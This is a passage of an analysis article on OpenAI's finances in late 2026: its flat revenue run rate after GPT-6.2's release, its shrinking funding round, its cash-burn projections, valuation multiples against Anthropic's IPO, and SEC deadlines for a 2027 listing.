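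The stall won't show in OpenAI's quarterly revenue for some time. A steady run rate of $50 billion brings in $12.5 billion a quarter, which is 25% more than OpenAI made in the third quarter, because sales in July were much lower. OpenAI forecasts nearly $13 billion for the fourth quarter (杨, 2026, *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*), and it could come close to that without any growth since September. If sales are still flat in March, revenue in the first quarter of 2027 will be no higher than in the fourth quarter of 2026.

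On 4 December investors sold shares in companies that depend on AI spending. CoreWeave, which supplies OpenAI, fell 12%, and its competitors Nebius and Iren fell 11% each. Nvidia lost almost 8% that day on a report that it would probably miss a deadline for filing its quarterly accounts, so OpenAI wasn't the only cause of the sell-off. Anthropic's shares closed 4% higher, according to Deutscher.

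### Why sales stalled

The Journal's sources put much of the blame on GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in mid-November. Several early testers said publicly that they disliked it. One "genuinely hated" parts of it and preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for coding, but praised GPT-6.2's ability to operate a computer.

Independent test results were much more favorable. On 17 November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked the flagship version, GPT-6.2 Astra, behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and found it strong in science (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Astra also did best among the general-purpose models the firm tested at controlling a simulated humanoid robot, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts.

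The testers' opinions and the benchmark results could both be right. A benchmark usually measures whether a model gets the answer, but a programmer who spends all day with a model also cares what it's like to work with. Ramp's data showed that most of the money is in programming, so a model that impresses scientists but disappoints programmers may not sell well. Anthropic had a similar problem earlier in the year, when Opus 4.8 led a coding benchmark but many users disliked it.

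However, GPT-6.2 was on sale for only about the last two weeks of the two-month stall. A more popular model might have revived sales in November, but something else must have held them back in October. The two rival products that Forlini mentions also came out too late to explain most of the stall. Google released its Neon model in late November, and it has been gaining share on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, in December, after those two months.

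A gap in OpenAI's releases fits the dates better. In early October, 第一财经 reported that OpenAI had paused some work on its most advanced models after a series of safety incidents. The pause covered training, testing and running them with tools, which are other software a model can operate. Agents, the product OpenAI most wanted to sell to customers, depend on tools. OpenAI had also reportedly abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release that month. Customers therefore had to wait until mid-November for a new flagship, up to six weeks longer than OpenAI had planned.

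Anthropic's run rate was growing quickly again in October, so businesses in general were still increasing their spending on AI. Some of the growth OpenAI had planned for probably went to Anthropic.

The Journal's sources also said that OpenAI's existing customers hadn't increased their spending. That does little to explain why sales stalled, but it mattered because most of the third-quarter growth in OpenAI's business sales had come from existing customers spending more rather than from new ones. Demand slowed among consumers as well as businesses, according to Deutscher, so a dispute over coding tools can't be the only cause.

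OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing" and that its enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter. This doesn't address the report, which covered the two months after that quarter. The company also told Forlini that its advertising was "scaling rapidly" and that it was working hard on Daybreak, its programme of cybersecurity products. Advertising had a run rate of $1 billion in August. Even if that had tripled by the end of November, it would have been only 6% of the total. If advertising and security sales grew in October and November while the total stayed flat, OpenAI's other sales must have shrunk.

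### The unfinished funding round

In September OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By the end of October it had cut the target to about $20 billion because some investors were reducing their commitments as AI shares fell, according to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI also lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion. By the start of December it had secured about $11 billion and had given investors more time to commit the rest, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026).

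These details come from the Financial Times, which spoke to six people familiar with the round. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* that investors complained they couldn't see enough of OpenAI's finances and worried about how fast it was spending. One financial adviser said that no wealthy client wanted to take part.

An investor in both companies told the newspaper that OpenAI was "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO". The listing may have made the second half of the round harder to fill, but OpenAI had already cut its target more than two weeks before Anthropic set its offer price. Some investors could have been saving money for Anthropic, whose plans were public by then, but the general fall in AI shares is a simpler explanation for the October cut.

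The missing $9 billion would cover only about ten weeks of OpenAI's cash needs at the 2026 rate. It matters more as a sign of investor demand, since OpenAI has usually raised more than it asked for. In June, however, PitchBook reported that OpenAI's advisers expected a 2026 listing to value the company at less than $1 trillion. If investors put in the $11 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, OpenAI has found some buyers at a higher price by waiting, though for much less money than an IPO would raise.

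### How long OpenAI's cash would last

Cash burn is the amount by which a company's spending exceeds the money its business brings in. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It burned $8 billion in 2025, and in February it was forecasting $25 billion for 2026.

OpenAI overshot that forecast even though its sales beat expectations. 杨 reports that the company now expects revenue of $35 billion for 2026, about 16% more than it previously forecast. Revenue is therefore roughly $5 billion higher and burn $20 billion higher, so total spending must be about $25 billion above plan. Most of the money goes on computing contracts and hardware, including a custom chip called Jalapeno and a consumer device.

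An unnamed source told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet. The figure may include assets other than cash, but it is consistent with 杨's report of more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September. Dividing $130 billion by $45 billion a year gives 2.9 years.

OpenAI is now burning cash faster than its average for 2026. It burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter, which leaves about $41 billion for the other nine months, an annual rate of $55 billion.

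| Assumption | Cash burned in a year | How long $130 billion lasts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's forecast for 2027 | $40 billion | 39 months |
| Average pace of 2026 | $45 billion | 35 months |
| Pace from April to December 2026 | $55 billion | 28 months |
| Revenue stays at $50 billion in 2027 and planned costs don't fall | $95 billion | 16 months |

If OpenAI has only $100 billion, the 35 months become 27.

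The last row of the table is a worst case. OpenAI's forecast for 2027 assumes that revenue triples to about $105 billion. If revenue stayed at $50 billion, the $55 billion shortfall would raise OpenAI's burn from $40 billion to $95 billion unless it cut its spending. It could, for example, delay the consumer device or train fewer models. Computing would be harder to cut, because OpenAI has signed contracts for much of it and may have to pay whether or not customers use it.

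To bring in $105 billion of revenue in 2027 from a starting run rate of $50 billion, OpenAI would have to grow by about 11% every month and finish the year with a run rate of about $175 billion. It grew by about 21% a month in the third quarter, so the forecast isn't absurd, but each month without growth would raise the rate needed for the rest of the year.

The contracts also become more expensive over time. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI expected its computing agreements to cost about $750 billion through 2030, according to 杨. Its total spending, roughly revenue plus cash burn, will be about $80 billion in 2026 and $145 billion in 2027. Even if all of that went to computing, OpenAI would still have to pay at least $525 billion from 2028 through 2030, or $175 billion a year. It will need much higher sales by then to keep its cash burn from rising.

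OpenAI's own longer forecast supports a similar conclusion. In July it told investors that it expected to burn $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, mostly on computing, according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*. If that total still holds, subtracting $85 billion for 2026 and 2027 leaves an average of about $64 billion a year from 2028 to 2030. If OpenAI started 2027 with $130 billion, it would then run out of cash in the first half of 2029.

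OpenAI doesn't have to list in 2027 to stay in business, but it needs a great deal of new money before 2029. Borrowing would be expensive because OpenAI has no credit rating from any major agency (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). A listing is the most obvious alternative to more private rounds like the one OpenAI is struggling to finish.

### What investors pay for a dollar of revenue

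OpenAI's target valuation of $1.25 trillion is 25 times its net annualized revenue of $50 billion. OpenAI's gross run rate, the measure Anthropic uses for its own sales, was about $70 billion in September. If partners still keep the same share, the valuation is about 18 times gross revenue.

Anthropic's latest published run rate is $81 billion gross, as of the end of October. Cloud companies handled about 44% of its sales in the first nine months of the year. If they keep 20% of those sales, their cut is about 9% of the total (44% × 20%), leaving Anthropic about $74 billion net.

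| | Valuation | Multiple of net revenue | Multiple of gross revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, target for the funding round | $1.25 trillion | 25 ($1,250bn ÷ $50bn) | 18 ($1,250bn ÷ $70bn) |
| Anthropic, at its offer price | $1.49 trillion | 20 ($1,490bn ÷ $74bn) | 18 ($1,490bn ÷ $81bn) |
| Anthropic, 3 December | $2.18 trillion | 29 ($2,180bn ÷ $74bn) | 27 ($2,180bn ÷ $81bn) |

Anthropic's valuations are fully diluted, as private valuations normally are. OpenAI's leaves out the new money, which would add at most $20 billion.

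OpenAI was asking private investors to pay the same multiple as Anthropic's IPO investors on gross figures, and a quarter more on net figures. That seems a lot for a company that isn't growing and lost $13.5 billion in three months, compared with $567 million at Anthropic. The high price probably explains the slow funding round better than Anthropic's success does. By 3 December OpenAI was cheaper than Anthropic on both measures, but only because Anthropic's shares had risen so much.

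An investor in both companies told the Financial Times that "they do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another," presumably thinking Anthropic was worth far more. The newspaper reported that Anthropic had listed at $1.5 trillion and was trading at $1.4 trillion, not far above OpenAI's target. Those two figures probably count different shares. Anthropic's existing shares were worth about $1.43 trillion on 30 November, while the $1.5 trillion figure is the company's fully diluted value at the offer price. On that fully diluted count, Anthropic was worth $1.92 trillion on 30 November. OpenAI's target was 35% below that, so the gap was already wider than the 20% the investor mentioned.

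### Listing first or waiting

Anthropic's listing brought it $117.6 billion before fees, more than ten times what OpenAI had secured in its private round by early December. That and the $131.7 billion Anthropic held in June total about $250 billion, nearly twice OpenAI's reported $130 billion. OpenAI is still waiting for the $35 billion that Amazon reportedly tied to an IPO or a technological milestone. In terms of capital, the case for listing first looks very strong.

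But OpenAI might not have been able to raise that much. When Anthropic went public, its operations brought in more cash than they used. OpenAI's adjusted costs in the third quarter were more than twice its revenue, and it would have had to disclose that in a prospectus during a sell-off. Anthropic's success is good evidence that public investors will put enormous sums into an AI lab, but weaker evidence that they would have put them into OpenAI.

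The first lab to list can also benefit from scarcity. Investors who wanted to own a leading AI lab had few other choices on the stock market, apart from companies like Google and SpaceX that do many other things. Scarcity could explain the 46% rise in Anthropic's shares by 3 December, but so could the small number of shares available to trade. OpenAI's listing will be a test of this, because investors will then have an alternative to Anthropic. Some may sell one to buy the other, which would hurt both prices.

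Listing first also lets a company influence how investors judge its competitors. Anthropic's prospectus gave investors audited accounts, which they now compare with OpenAI's leaked losses. Listing first would only have delayed this comparison for OpenAI, since Anthropic would have published its accounts within months. In September, before the prospectus came out, investors were already asking OpenAI for revenue figures calculated the same way as Anthropic's.

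*OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (The News International, 2026) quotes a Financial Times passage suggesting that OpenAI fears becoming the Lyft to Anthropic's Uber. The Financial Times thought it was too soon to say that OpenAI had missed its chance. The comparison is a poor argument for listing quickly, since Lyft listed six weeks before Uber in 2019 and remained the smaller company. Lyft's shares fell after the listing, and Uber then had to price its own near the bottom of the planned range.

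That history supports one reason for waiting, which is that a rival's listing can show how much investors will pay. Anthropic's shares were below their offer price in the week of 23 November, a bad sign for OpenAI, but by 3 December the signs were excellent. If investors valued OpenAI's revenue as highly as Anthropic's, OpenAI would be worth about $1.47 trillion based on net revenue, or about $1.88 trillion based on gross revenue. Forlini thinks Anthropic's gains could bode well for OpenAI if it recovers and times its offering well.

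So far, though, OpenAI has benefited little from Anthropic's share price. On 4 December Anthropic's shares rose while those of companies that depend on OpenAI's spending fell, which suggests that investors see the two labs more as competitors than as similar investments. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless the mood about AI improves quickly.

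Waiting also gives OpenAI time to reduce its losses before it has to publish them. The news since 19 November has been poor, though two weeks is too short a period to judge by. OpenAI forecasts that its cash burn will be only $5 billion lower in 2027 than in 2026. Burn per dollar of revenue would fall from about $1.29 to 38 cents, but nearly all of that improvement depends on revenue tripling.

Staying private has kept OpenAI's full accounts out of view, but its stalled run rate, larger burn and unfinished round all leaked within four days of each other. OpenAI had no published accounts to put the leaks in context. CNBC quoted a source who said the company "believes broader trend lines remain strong", but outsiders can't check that. Secrecy may now be costing OpenAI money, since investors in the round complained about it.

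Being private still protects OpenAI in some ways. It had no public share price to fall when the Journal published a bad number, so employees' pay didn't lose value overnight. Nvidia's shares fell 8% over a late filing, a problem that a private company could have sorted out quietly.

### What OpenAI would have to file

OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). This fits what Friar told staff in August, that OpenAI would list in 2027 or sooner, although EconoTimes calls it a delay.

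OpenAI submitted its confidential draft in June, so the SEC may have finished much of its review. OpenAI still has to file the S-1 publicly, with three years of audited results, and then an amendment with a price range, as Anthropic did in the autumn. It also has to file a short Form 8-A, which registers the shares for trading on an exchange.

SEC rules also limit how old the accounts can be. Results for the third quarter are too old after about the middle of February, when a company has to include audited accounts for the full year. By mid-May it needs the first quarter as well. Anthropic took 24 days from its public filing to its first trade, close to the practical minimum. At the same pace, OpenAI's deadlines would be roughly these:

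| First trade no later than | Newest accounts needed | Last date for the public S-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-February 2027 | July to September 2026 | 20 January |
| Mid-May 2027 | Full year 2026, audited | 20 April |
| 30 June 2027 | January to March 2027 | 4 June |
| 31 December 2027 | July to September 2027 | 7 December |

A listing by mid-February seems unlikely while OpenAI is still trying to fill a private round. In April or early May, it could use audited accounts for 2026, which would show fourth-quarter revenue up about 25% even if its run rate hadn't moved since September. Investors would still ask about the months after those accounts end, as they did with Anthropic, which gave them a preview of its third quarter. If sales pick up over the winter, OpenAI may prefer to wait for first-quarter accounts that show the improvement, which would leave about six weeks to list before the end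 of June.
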